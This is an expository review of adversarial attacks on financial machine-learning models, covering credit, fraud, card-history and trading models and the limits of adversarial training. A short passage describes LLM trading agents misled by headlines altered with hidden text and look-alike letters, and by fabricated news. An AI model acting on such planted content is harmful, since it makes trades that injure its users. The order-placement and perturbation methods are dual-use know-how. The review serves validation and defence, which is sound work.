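In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) reports that attacks do nearly twice as much damage when markets are under stress. Baviskar sorted Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of expected swings in US share prices, into a calm group (VIX below 15) and a stressed group (VIX above 20). Baviskar then trained a separate boosted-tree model on each group and attacked 2,000 test loans per group, using PGD with ε = 0.1.

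| | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 166,027 | 100,976 |
| AUC before and after the attack | 1.0000, 0.9554 | 1.0000, 0.9123 |
| Accuracy before and after | 99.9%, 59.4% | 99.7%, 61.6% |
| Predicted loss per loan before and after | 157 dollars, 491 dollars | 162 dollars, 482 dollars |

AUC fell by 0.088 in the stressed group and by 0.045 in the calm one, a ratio of 1.97. Accuracy and predicted loss both worsened slightly more in the calm group, so the finding that the stressed group was more vulnerable depends on using AUC as the measure.

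A bigger problem is that the AUC was 1.0000 before the attack. Nobody can predict consumer defaults that well from an application form. The network that Niewzwaag and colleagues trained on Lending Club loans reached 0.90.

The most likely explanation for the perfect score is that the inputs revealed the outcome. Lending Club's public file includes columns filled in after the loan began, such as the total repaid and the money recovered after a charge-off. Only charged-off loans have recoveries, so a model given that column can classify loans with little other information. Baviskar does not list the features, attributes the perfect score to how well they separate the two classes, and treats the score as a clean baseline. If the later columns were among the inputs, the attack altered a repayment history that did not exist when the borrower applied.

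Some of the error rates are also impossible as described. Baviskar reports that flagging the riskiest 10% of calm loans misses only 2.9% of defaults. But 348 of the 2,000 calm loans (17.4%) default, so flagging 200 loans must miss at least 148 defaulters, or 43%. The same table is the source of the study's other main claim, that missed defaults rise almost three times as much under stress. That claim compares an increase of 1.4 percentage points with one of 4.1, or roughly five extra missed defaulters with 15. At the two stricter cut-offs, the increases in the two groups are about the same.

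Most of the lost accuracy probably came from good borrowers misclassified as defaulters. In the calm group, the attacked model made 812 errors, of which at most 348 could be missed defaults. Its AUC was still 0.955, so it ranked most defaulters as riskier than most good borrowers, and raising the cut-off would correct many of the errors.

Even without these faults, the comparison would not isolate market stress. The stressed model had 39% fewer loans to learn from, which could make it easier to attack. The United States had no recession in 2014 or 2015, and share volatility in the month a loan was made is weak evidence of the borrower's finances when the loan defaulted. The idea is still worth testing, preferably with models trained on equal numbers of loans, using only what the lender knew when the borrower applied, and over a period that includes an economic downturn.

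This study reports that explanations degraded by 24.4% while AUC fell by 8.8%, and presents this as support for the early-warning claim. However, the two percentages measure different things. The 24.4% is the difference between attacked loans in the stressed and calm groups, whereas the 8.8% compares stressed loans before and after the attack.

### A bank's overdraft model

The 2020 study by Ghamizi and colleagues is still unusual because it tested a bank's own system, a random forest that had handled more than 400,000 overdraft requests at BGL BNP Paribas over 30 months. The model automatically approved requests it classified as safe and sent the rest to staff, so a request that fooled it also avoided human review. On test data it had an AUC of 0.88 and an accuracy of 80%. An attacker could change 16 of the 46 features in each request.

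The researchers first ran standard attacks on test requests that the model had classified correctly. They then ran their evolutionary search on 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected. The search optimized for four goals at once: obeying the bank's rules, raising the overdraft amount, flipping the decision and keeping the change small. The researchers also removed individual goals to see what each contributed.

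| Attack | Decisions flipped | Flipped and obeying the rules | Also worth over 1,000 currency units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping splits in the trees | 74.86% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD on a substitute network | 17.30% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner on a substitute network | 80.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Evolutionary search, all four goals | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| Search without the small-change goal | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
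| Search without the overdraft-amount goal | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |

Without the goal of keeping changes small, the search moved so far from the original request that it never returned to a valid one.

Ghamizi and colleagues report more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples, but these came from only about 340 requests. That is roughly 40 per request, the number of candidates the search keeps at a time. Most of the examples are probably variants of the same few attacks, so the 8.45% figure is more useful.

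With features scaled from 0 to 1, the changes had an average L2 distance of around 0.9, enough to move one feature across almost its whole range. The search scored hundreds of thousands of altered versions of each request and took about 24 days to process all 4,000 requests. A customer could not run such a search through the bank's payment system. The study therefore shows that feasible weaknesses existed, but not that customers could easily have found them.

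To fix the model, the researchers retrained it on 4,000 of the successful examples and repeated the attack on 4,000 new requests. None of these attempts succeeded, so the attack's true success rate against the retrained model is probably below 0.1%.

The retrained forest may have learned mainly to reject very large requests, because the search had pushed the overdraft amount to the maximum the system allowed. An attacker who asked for less might still succeed. The study does not give the retrained model's accuracy on honest requests. The researchers suggested running the retrained model alongside the original and treating a request as suspicious if only the original approved it.

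*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (Raff, Kukla and colleagues, 2025) studies firms that manipulate their financial reports to hide distress. Here too, the attacker has to meet two conflicting objectives, and existing attacks failed on this data as a result. Business lenders face better-resourced attackers than consumer lenders do, since a distressed firm may have millions of dollars at stake and can study published financial models.

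### Different kinds of credit model

*Tabular foundation models*, a newer type of network, are also vulnerable. They are pre-trained on many tables, then read a lender's past records as examples instead of training on them in the usual way. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested several against CAPGD and CAA, the attacks that respect rules between features, on datasets that included Lending Club loans. The foundation models were generally easier to fool than the best ordinary models. Two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, also caught fewer of the Lending Club defaults before any attack.

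*Security and Robustness of Automated Credit Decision Algorithms* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, tests attacks that are closer to what an applicant could do. It changes only income, debt ratio and credit utilisation, with perturbation limits from 0.05 to 0.30, and compares logistic regression with XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program. XGBoost predicted defaults better, but its decisions changed significantly more often under attack.

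One plausible reason is that a tree's score jumps at each split. Lowering utilisation from 66% to 64.9% cut the logit by 0.7 in the earlier tree example, but would cut it by only 0.05 in the four-feature logistic regression. In the thesis, simple retraining on attacked records also reduced the weakness but did not remove it.

*Graph neural networks for credit default prediction*, by Papalamprou and Terzis in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, tests two graph neural networks under FGSM and PGD attacks. Both score each borrower partly on the records of borrowers with similar financial and demographic features. GraphSAGE combines information from these similar borrowers, while a graph attention network also learns how much weight to give each one. The attention network kept more of its predictive power under attack. After tuning and adversarial training, the graph models had higher AUCs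 than logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees.

For a graph model, the threat model must also specify whose records the attacker can change. Suppose the logit falls by 0.4 for each unit of the applicant's own income and by another 0.4 for each unit of the neighbours' average income. Raising everyone's income by 0.1 lowers the logit by 0.08, but an applicant who raises only their own income by 0.1 lowers it by 0.04. Changing income can also change the applicant's neighbours, because the links depend on the same features. A test that keeps the links fixed would miss this effect, so a validator should rebuild them after each change.

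### Loan descriptions

Some peer-to-peer lending platforms let borrowers describe in their own words why they need the money. In *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, Schwab and Kriebel (2026) tested credit-scoring models that process these descriptions with transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Small changes in wording that kept the meaning substantially altered the models' outputs.

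Applicants can more realistically manipulate the text they write than most columns in a loan record. They control all of the text and can reword it freely, and a lender can't check their choice of words against a document such as a payslip. Text has no natural ε, so the usual requirement is that the new wording keep the original meaning.

On a platform that sets interest rates by risk, an error in the risk score leads to the wrong rate. A simplified example is a one-year loan on which the lender loses everything if the borrower defaults. If the chance of default is 10%, the lender needs an interest rate of 11.1% to break even. If a reworded description lowers the estimated chance to 8%, the lender will charge only 8.7% and lose an average of $217 on each $10,000 loan.

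Schwab and Kriebel found that adversarial training made the models more robust without making their predictions worse. Their other remedy, topic modelling, gives a more stable representation of each borrower's description by reducing it to a mixture of subjects, such as debt consolidation or home repairs. In their economic analysis, robust models reduced mispricing and left both lenders and borrowers better off.

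### Fraud models

In the card-fraud study by Fok and colleagues, FGSM lowered the logistic regression's precision from 17% to 11% and the share of frauds it caught from 92% to 56%. The test set held about 98 frauds, so the model caught about 90 before the attack and 55 after it, with roughly 440 false alarms in both cases. Bank staff would have to investigate nine alerts to find one fraud, instead of six. The attack probably has the fault described earlier, so the model may be weaker than these results suggest. However, the attack had no feasibility rules, so real thieves may not be able to exploit the weakness.

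For the master's project *Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Fraud Detection in Financial Systems* at San José State University, Kapdi (2026) tested ten types of attack on five models, including logistic regression, tree ensembles and neural networks, using the IEEE-CIS online payments dataset. Performance collapsed, and adversarial training restored much of the robustness. The collapse needs cautious interpretation because when Zeng and colleagues attacked a network on the same dataset without enforcing rules, none of the records that fooled it was feasible.

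### Why the drops cannot be ranked

| Study | Data and model | Attack and budget | What could change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baviskar, credit network | Unnamed credit data; neural network | Untargeted FGSM and PGD, ε = 0.05 | Features within valid ranges | AUC from 0.735 to 0.658 |
| Baviskar, market stress | Lending Club; boosted trees | PGD with estimated gradients, ε = 0.1 | Features within valid ranges | AUC from 1.000 to 0.955 (calm) or 0.912 (stressed) |
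| Ghamizi and colleagues | Bank overdrafts; random forest | Evolutionary search, no fixed budget | 16 of 46 features, under the bank's rules | 8.45% of correct rejections reversed |
| *Security and Robustness of Automated Credit Decision Algorithms* | Credit applications; logistic regression and XGBoost | Budgets of 0.05 to 0.30 | Three self-reported features | XGBoost less robust |
| Papalamprou and Terzis | Credit defaults; graph networks | FGSM and PGD | Borrowers' features | Attention network more robust |
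| Schwab and Kriebel | Peer-to-peer loans; transformers | Rewording that keeps the meaning | Loan descriptions | Substantial changes in scores |
| Fok and colleagues | Card payments; logistic regression | FGSM on detected frauds, ε = 2.2 | Every column | Frauds caught from 92% to 56% |

The budgets are in different units, and so are the effects. In the invented portfolio from the validation example, shifting every defaulter's logit by 0.14 lowered AUC from 0.760 to 0.728 and reversed 9.4% of correct refusals. If the attack also shifted every good borrower's logit by 0.14 in the opposite direction, AUC would fall twice as far, to 0.695, even though the model and the size of the shift are the same.

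A model's starting AUC also matters. The stressed-market model lost more AUC than Baviskar's credit network, 0.088 against 0.077. But even after the attack, it ranked borrowers far better than the credit network did before being attacked, probably because of the leaked answers.

Studies also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. He et al. illustrate a "minor yet realistic" change with a record from a German credit dataset. The loan grows from 2,384 to 4,606 marks, its term from 24 to 31.3 months, and the borrower's age drops from 64 to 58.6. The model then predicts a default. But a borrower cannot become five years younger. The new prediction could also be correct, because a loan almost twice as large may be riskier.

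Results from the two studies are hard to compare even when converted to a common measure. Fok and colleagues' attack fooled the model on about 40% of the frauds it had caught, compared with 8.45% of correct rejections in the overdraft study. This difference does not establish that the overdraft model was nearly five times as robust, because the choice of attack and rules made a larger difference within the overdraft study. Success rates there ranged from 80%, when any flipped decision counted, to 8.45%, when the altered request had to obey the bank's rules and be worth stealing.

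## Attacks on trading models and transaction histories

A trading model uses a sequence, such as the last 25 minutes of prices, to forecast what comes next. Some banks also use models that process a customer's card payments in order. These models are harder to attack than a loan model, which scores one record at a time. Past prices are public and fixed, so the attacker can influence only new entries and has to act before knowing what the market will do. Unless the attacker controls the data feed, each change also requires a real order or payment, which can cost money.

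Sequences also overlap, so a model that reads 25 one-minute prices and makes a forecast every minute uses each price in 25 successive windows. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that earlier attacks treat each window separately. Such an attack may raise the 10:05 price in one window and lower it in the next, although a real price has only one value at a given time. Their attack combines the gradients from every window that contains a price, then makes the same change to that price in all of them. But the loss they describe compares the forecast with later values, which an attacker in a live market would not yet know.

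### One perturbation for many moments

Attackers can get around the unknown future with a universal perturbation, a single pattern of changes that works on most inputs. The attacker computes it in advance from past windows x₁, x₂, …, by looking for the pattern *v* that best pushes all of them towards a target forecast *t*:

minimise Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + v), t), with ‖v‖ ≤ ε

The attacker does all the gradient calculations at this stage, and during the attack only adds *v* to the incoming data. FGSM gives a universal perturbation for a logistic regression, but in a neural network the best direction varies between inputs, so *v* is a compromise. Still, if raising the latest price pushed the forecast up in 80 of 100 past windows, it will probably do so in the next one.

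Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, built such patterns for three neural networks that forecast whether a share price would rise or fall over the next five minutes. Their method works through past windows in batches:

1. Start with *v* at zero and add it to a batch of windows.
2. If too few of them get the target forecast, use BIM to find the smallest extra change that fixes this.
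3. Add that change to *v*, and shrink *v* if it exceeds the L2 budget.
4. Repeat with other batches until enough of all the windows get the target forecast.

For each stock, they used 120 windows from three days in January 2018, then tested the patterns on the following six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or 4 cents on a 141-dollar share. On average, the networks forecast a rise in more than 92% of the altered windows, although prices rose in only half of them. Accuracy therefore fell from about 67% to at most 58%. Random changes of the same size hardly affected how often the networks forecast a rise. The patterns worked least well in the week of February 2, when the market fell sharply.

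These attackers control the data feed, either as a dishonest broker or by breaking into the connection, and place no trades themselves. A trader could therefore catch them by comparing prices from two brokers, but Nehemya and colleagues note that the comparison costs money and that feeds often differ slightly even without an attack.

The overlap between windows also makes the attack harder. Suppose the pattern adds 3 cents to the newest price and nothing to the one before. A minute later, the newest price has become the one before, so the pattern now requires the 3 cents to be removed from it. The researchers tested separately sampled windows, which would not reveal this problem. Against a bot that stores the prices it receives, the attacker could deliver the full pattern only once every 25 minutes.

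### Orders as perturbations

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, studied an attacker who has no access to the feed and can only place orders. An exchange's order book lists the shares that traders are offering to buy or sell at each price. The models read one number from it every hundredth of a second, the size-weighted average of the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices:

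average = Σ (price × shares) / Σ shares

If there are orders to buy 1,000 shares at $9.00 and to sell 1,000 at $9.02, the average price, weighted by order size, is $9.01. An offer to sell another 100 at $9.02 raises it to $9.0105, although nobody has traded. The models used a minute of these averages to forecast whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later.

The attack follows the gradient to choose whole numbers of shares to add. A simulator keeps each order in the book until a trade takes place at its price. The researchers capped the capital needed to place the orders at $100,000. They also tried random orders worth more than $2 million.

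| Stock and model | Accuracy, no attack | Random orders | Chosen orders | Average capital for chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford, fully connected network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM (a network for sequences) | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, fully connected network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |

Guessing would be right a third of the time, so these models had little accuracy above chance to lose. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about 180 dollars each, compared with 9 for Ford, and traded less often. A change of one share was therefore coarser.

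The attacker needs capital to place the orders but loses money only if an order is filled and the price then moves the wrong way. If all $24,055 of Ford orders were buy orders and were filled before the price fell 2 cents, the attacker would lose about $53. Trades within a minute were rare and price moves tended to cancel out, so the average cost before fees was under a dollar.

This attack measures how unstable a model is, but nobody could carry it out, because it requires the model's weights, the correct answer and the whole minute of data, including the part that comes after the first orders. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also computed universal attacks, each a fixed schedule of orders set by time and distance from the best price. One schedule, built on a fully connected network for Ford stock, added 0.8% to the shares in the order book. Among forecasts that had been correct and different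 from the target, it changed 36% of that network's and 40% of the LSTM's to the target. The LSTM's vulnerability to this schedule suggests that gradient masking had protected it from the first attack.

### Changing the trend of a forecast

More recent work has attacked larger forecasting models. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, attacked N-HiTS, a neural network that used 100 days of share prices to forecast the next 20. The attack could change each daily price by up to 2% of the stock's median price.

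FGSM raised the average forecast error from 2.15 to 2.57 dollars, and BIM raised it to 3.38. A larger error does not necessarily help an attacker, who usually wants people to buy or sell. Luszczynski therefore wrote a loss function that rewards a steeper slope between the forecast's first and last points. An attack using this loss doubled the slope, from 3.4 to 6.8 cents a day, but raised the average error only to 2.26 dollars, so a validator who checked only forecast error would have missed it.

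The attack needs the model's gradients and rewrites months of price history, so Luszczynski assumes malware is running inside the forecasting software. Luszczynski does not test whether trading on the altered forecasts would lose money.

### Adding payments to a card history

A bank customer cannot delete old card payments but can make new ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on models that use a customer's payments to predict the customer's age group or whether they will default or leave the bank. Each payment has an amount and a merchant category, such as "pharmacy".

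The network represents each transaction category as a list of numbers, so the attack can use gradients even though the categories themselves have none. It takes an FGSM step on that list and picks the real category whose numbers are closest to the result. The attack chooses categories this way using a substitute model trained on other customers' data, then adds the chosen payments to the end of the transaction history.

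The default model's histories averaged 268 payments. Six added payments changed this share of its predictions:

| Attacker's model | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| The target itself | 86% |
| A substitute of the same type | 56% |
| A substitute of a different type, against another target | 36% |

Fursov and colleagues call their measure accuracy, but their formula counts the predictions that the attack leaves unchanged, and some of the values are higher than the model's accuracy before the attack. Predictions also change in both directions, so some of the changes would hurt the customer.

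The added payments could be small. In a test on one of the age models, adding a single payment changed between 80% and 99% of predictions, with no clear link to the limit on the payment's amount. The model relied mainly on the payment's category. However, the attack used the same few categories repeatedly, and a detector trained on examples of it recognised the altered histories at least 99% of the time. A detector trained without such examples might do worse.

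*πCreds* (2026) includes a similar attack with a spending limit. The attack starts with several copies of the cheapest useful payment, randomly swaps them for other payments, and keeps a swap if it raises the loss and total spending stays within the limit.

Card thieves face a further difficulty because fraud models compare a new payment with the cardholder's earlier ones. According to *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), previous attacks assume that the thief has infected the victim's device and can read the earlier payments. Some fraud models also use the payment terminal's history, so the thief would have to control the terminal as well.

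### Altered tweets and false news

In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three models that forecast share prices from tweets and past prices. An attacker cannot edit other people's tweets, so the attack is to repost one with a single word changed. In one example, replacing "filled" with "exercised" in a tweet about the mining company BHP changed the forecast from a rise to a fall. The more effective version of the attack on each model reversed 16% to 20% of correct forecasts, while random word changes reversed 5% to 12%.

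The researchers attacked only correct forecasts, which requires knowing the next day's price. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and an attack reverses one in six of the forecasts it targets. If the attacker targets only correct forecasts, accuracy falls to 50%. An attacker who can't tell which forecasts are correct and targets them all also corrects some mistakes, so accuracy falls only to 56.7%.

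Newer trading systems give the news to a large language model, which decides what to buy or sell. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov altered one day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text that a person would not notice. Annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.7, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026).

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, instead used plainly visible false reports, such as the arrest of a chief executive. These changed 62% of the decisions of a trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini. In a smaller test of five strong attacks, they changed 45% of GPT-5's decisions. Both models are now well behind the leading ones. In a test on one stock, removing the named source or the urgent tone from the arrest story cut its success rate from 100% to zero. An invented arrest is not a small perturbation,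 and its size cannot be measured with ε.

### Does a wrong forecast lose money?

An attack that changes a trading agent's decisions can increase its profit by luck, because the result depends on how prices later move. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks, giving the agent 10,000 dollars and letting it borrow another 10,000. A single false report left it slightly better off on average. Repeated good news left it 1,309 dollars ahead of the same agent without the attack, mostly because one stock rose strongly, while repeated bad news cost it 309 dollars.

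The harm from corrupting a forecast also depends on whether the forecast was useful. Xie and colleagues report that their attack cost a simulated investor an extra 3,200 dollars out of 10,000 over about two years. The portfolio ended at 43% of its starting value with the attack and 75% without it, so following the model lost money even without the attack. *Track or Follow?* (2026) found no detectable link between a news-reading system's forecasts and later returns. Reversing such forecasts would mainly change trading costs and risk.

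A hypothetical example shows what an attack on a useful model might cost. A bot buys 1,000 shares whenever it forecasts a rise and sells them five minutes later. The price moves 7 cents up or down in that time, the bot's forecasts are right 67% of the time, and trading costs 1 cent a share, so the bot earns about 14 dollars per trade. If an attacker makes it forecast a rise every time, its forecasts are right half the time, and it loses 10 dollars per trade while trading twice as often. The attacker gains nothing from this unless they hold a position of their own.

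Other traders could strengthen or undo the effect. If many bots read the same false signal and buy together, they push the price up and make the forecast come true for a while. Misleading orders can also move the price directly. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) finds that an order's effect on the price fades quickly with distance from the best price, although distant orders can still matter briefly. However, faster traders may accept the attacker's orders before the victim reacts, leaving the attacker with unwanted shares.

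Goldblum and colleagues replay recorded order books, so none of these reactions appear in their results. Their simulator also treats an order as filled at the first trade at its price, whereas a real exchange usually fills older orders first. Real orders might therefore stay visible longer, which would help the attacker. Delays would hurt the attacker, because the schedule has to line up with a 60-second window that the attacker cannot see.

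Placing orders to mislead other traders can be unlawful manipulation, even when done as a test. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing, the placing of orders with the intention of cancelling them. Goldblum and colleagues' attack produced some patterns that resemble spoofing. Wang and Saxena note that regulators also apply manipulation rules to false news.

A validator should run the test in a simulator, ideally one in which other traders respond. They can compute a universal perturbation on one month of data and apply it to a later month, so that the attack cannot use future data. Starting the attack's orders a few hundredths of a second early or late shows how much the result depends on timing. The validator should also compare the bot's profit after fees under the attack with its profit under random orders that need the same capital.

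## Retraining models on attacked data

If a validator finds that small changes flip too many decisions, the developers can retrain the model on altered records that keep their true labels. This method, called adversarial training, raised a network's PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316 in FraudBench. It can also make a model look much more robust than it is, so the retrained model needs a more careful test than the original did.

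### One training step

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the records as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst version of each record that the budget allows. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write this as

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where θ stands for the model's weights. The maximum is the attack and the minimum is the training. For most neural networks nobody can find the maximum exactly, so developers approximate it with FGSM or PGD.

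Take the defaulter from the first worked example, with a scaled income of −0.2, a scaled utilisation of 0.5 and a score of 0.746 for repaying. One training step, using FGSM with ε = 0.05, goes like this:

1. Attack the record using the model's current weights. Income becomes −0.15, utilisation becomes 0.45, and the score rises to 0.755, enough for approval at a threshold of 0.75.
2. Keep the label "charged off" and calculate how the loss on the altered record changes with each weight. The rates are −0.113 for the income weight, 0.340 for the utilisation weight and 0.755 for the constant.
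3. Move each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the income weight goes from 0.5 to 0.511, the utilisation weight from −0.4 to −0.434 and the constant from 1.38 to 1.305.

The altered record now scores 0.737, so the lender refuses the loan. Training must rerun the attack the next time it reaches this defaulter, because the weights will have changed and the old perturbation may no longer be the worst one.

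In logistic regression, the attack moves every logit toward the wrong class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore penalizes large weights, and a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the model's predictions more than the attack on that feature worsens them. In the earlier example with two correlated features, adversarial training with ε = 0.1 would reduce the weight on card balance to zero.

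| Features used | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation and balance | 72.8% | 60.9% |
| Utilisation only | 69.1% | 65.5% |

The lender gives up 3.7 points of accuracy on honest applications and gains 4.6 points on altered ones.

Developers often train on a mixture of altered and unaltered inputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained an image network on batches of 32 pictures, altered half of each batch, and gave each altered picture 0.3 times the weight of an unaltered one. They also drew a new perturbation size, ε, for every picture, because networks trained with a single ε resisted only perturbations of that size.

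The main drawback is computing time. Wong and colleagues estimate that training with N steps of PGD takes about N times as long as ordinary training, while FGSM only doubles the time for each pass through the data. This makes FGSM attractive for training, but it has two well-known failures.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained one network on FGSM examples and tested it with FGSM. It classified attacked pictures more accurately than unaltered ones, getting between 86.2% and 88.7% of them right, depending on ε, compared with 76.6% of the unaltered pictures.

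They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to choose the perturbation, and its single step changes the picture in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to recognise the change and read the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used an attack that didn't need the true label, or one with many steps, whose results are more varied. They recommend using the model's predicted label instead of the true one.

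The cause may be broader than the use of true labels. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with an attack that did not use them. For a range of small perturbation budgets, the gradient step on the retrained network lowered the loss instead of raising it.

A network trained on single-step attacks may have almost no defence against a better attack. Kurakin and colleagues trained one network to resist single steps towards the least likely class, and it kept an accuracy of about 74% under that attack. When they took many small steps towards the same class, its accuracy fell to 1.5% at the largest perturbation budget, compared with 0.7% for a network with no adversarial training.

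Validators can check an attack by comparing a model's loss on clean and attacked data. If the loss is lower on the attacked data, the attack is faulty. Leaving a record unchanged is always within the budget, so the worst permitted change can never produce a lower loss than no change.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Label leaking is visible because it inflates the score on attacked data. In the other failure, resistance to FGSM stays high while resistance to PGD collapses, so a developer who tests only with FGSM will miss it. Wong and colleagues, who named this failure catastrophic overfitting, trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

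| Training attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of ε | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The collapse is sudden. In a network described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under PGD attacks dropped and accuracy under FGSM attacks jumped around the 13th pass through the training data. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to gradient masking, which the network learns as a way to defeat a simple attack.

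Wong and colleagues attribute the problem to the training examples. FGSM from the original image moves each pixel by either ε or nothing, so the network never trains on the values in between. The two-feature default model used earlier to explain PGD also fails at an intermediate value. It declined the defaulter when both features moved by the full 0.1, but approved the same person when the first feature moved by only 0.05. A lender using such a model would approve an applicant who exaggerated half as much as one it declined.

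A random start fills in the missing values, which is why it fixed the training in the table. Wong and colleagues conclude that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD. This holds up well on handwritten digits. For a small network at ε = 0.1, they could calculate the exact worst-case accuracy, which was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. On CIFAR-10, PGD did 4.6 points better in their results, but took 69 minutes of training instead of 12.

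Fast training methods still routinely have to deal with this problem. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several later remedies, including GradAlign, which keeps the gradients at the original and altered inputs similar, and N-FGSM, which uses stronger perturbations and drops the projection step. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for checking whether a new method avoids the collapse.

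Credit models are small enough that a bank can usually run PGD training. If it uses FGSM instead, it should measure accuracy under PGD on a small batch throughout training and stop when that accuracy drops.

### Three kinds of credit model

Niewzwaag and colleagues carried out the most detailed experiment on adversarial training for credit scoring. They used their Lending Club loans to train a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer adapted to tables. For each kind of model they trained one version on clean data and five on a mixture of 80% clean and 20% altered records. They then tested every version on clean data and under four kinds of alteration:

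- FGSM with ε = 0.1, on features scaled from 0 to 1.
- PGD with the same budget and 40 steps of 0.01.
- DeepFool, with up to 100 steps and no fixed budget.
- Salt-and-pepper noise, which sets some values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some loan purposes and postal codes.

The first three methods could change only income and three measures of debt. The fifth altered training set combined data from all four methods. The table gives AUC averaged over five splits of the data and omits the versions trained on PGD and DeepFool.

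| Model | Trained on | Clean test | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Salt and pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Clean | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| | FGSM | 0.898 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.909 | 0.855 |
| | Salt and pepper | 0.903 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.861 | 0.863 |
| | Mixed | 0.900 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.858 |
| Neural network | Clean | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
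| | FGSM | 0.897 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.891 | 0.852 |
| | Salt and pepper | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| | Mixed | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.867 |
| Transformer | Clean | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| | FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| | Salt and pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| | Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

FGSM and PGD lowered the AUC of the logistic regression trained on clean data by the same amount, as expected for a linear model. In an average test set of 62,599 loans, either attack led the model to flag 1,335 fewer loans as defaults. DeepFool reduced AUC less because it stops once a record is just past the threshold, which moves the record only a little in the ranking. But it cut the share of defaulters caught from 75.8% to 56.2%, while FGSM cut it only to 65.0%.

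After training on FGSM examples, all three models scored slightly lower on the salt-and-pepper noise test than the versions trained on clean data. Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that defending against one attack makes a model look more resilient than it is, and they recommend mixed training for lenders who don't know what kind of attack to expect.

### When an attack helps the model

When the model is trained and tested on the same attack, it does better on attacked data than on clean data, which is a sign of label leaking. The transformer trained on FGSM examples has an AUC of 0.901 on clean loans and 0.980 on attacked ones. It catches 68.4% of defaulters when their records are unaltered and 94.4% when the records have been attacked. If a working lender's model behaved this way, defaulters would have a better chance of getting a loan by leaving their records unaltered.

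Niewzwaag and colleagues offer an explanation for the improvement. FGSM and PGD shift the changeable features by a fixed amount, and the retrained model learns to recognise the shift, which makes altered defaults easier to separate from good loans.

The rest of the explanation is inference from their results. The attacks pushed loans towards "fully paid" and seem to have shifted only defaulters' records. For every version of every model, the share of good borrowers classified correctly is identical on the clean, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool tests. A shifted record therefore always belonged to a defaulter, in both the training and test data, so a retrained model could identify defaulters by the shift.

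The shift may have been easy to spot. The median revolving balance is 11,181 dollars, and a tenth of the range is more than that unless the researchers removed all balances above about 112,000 dollars. An attack that lowered balances by a tenth of the range would then have pushed the balances of more than half of typical borrowers to zero or below.

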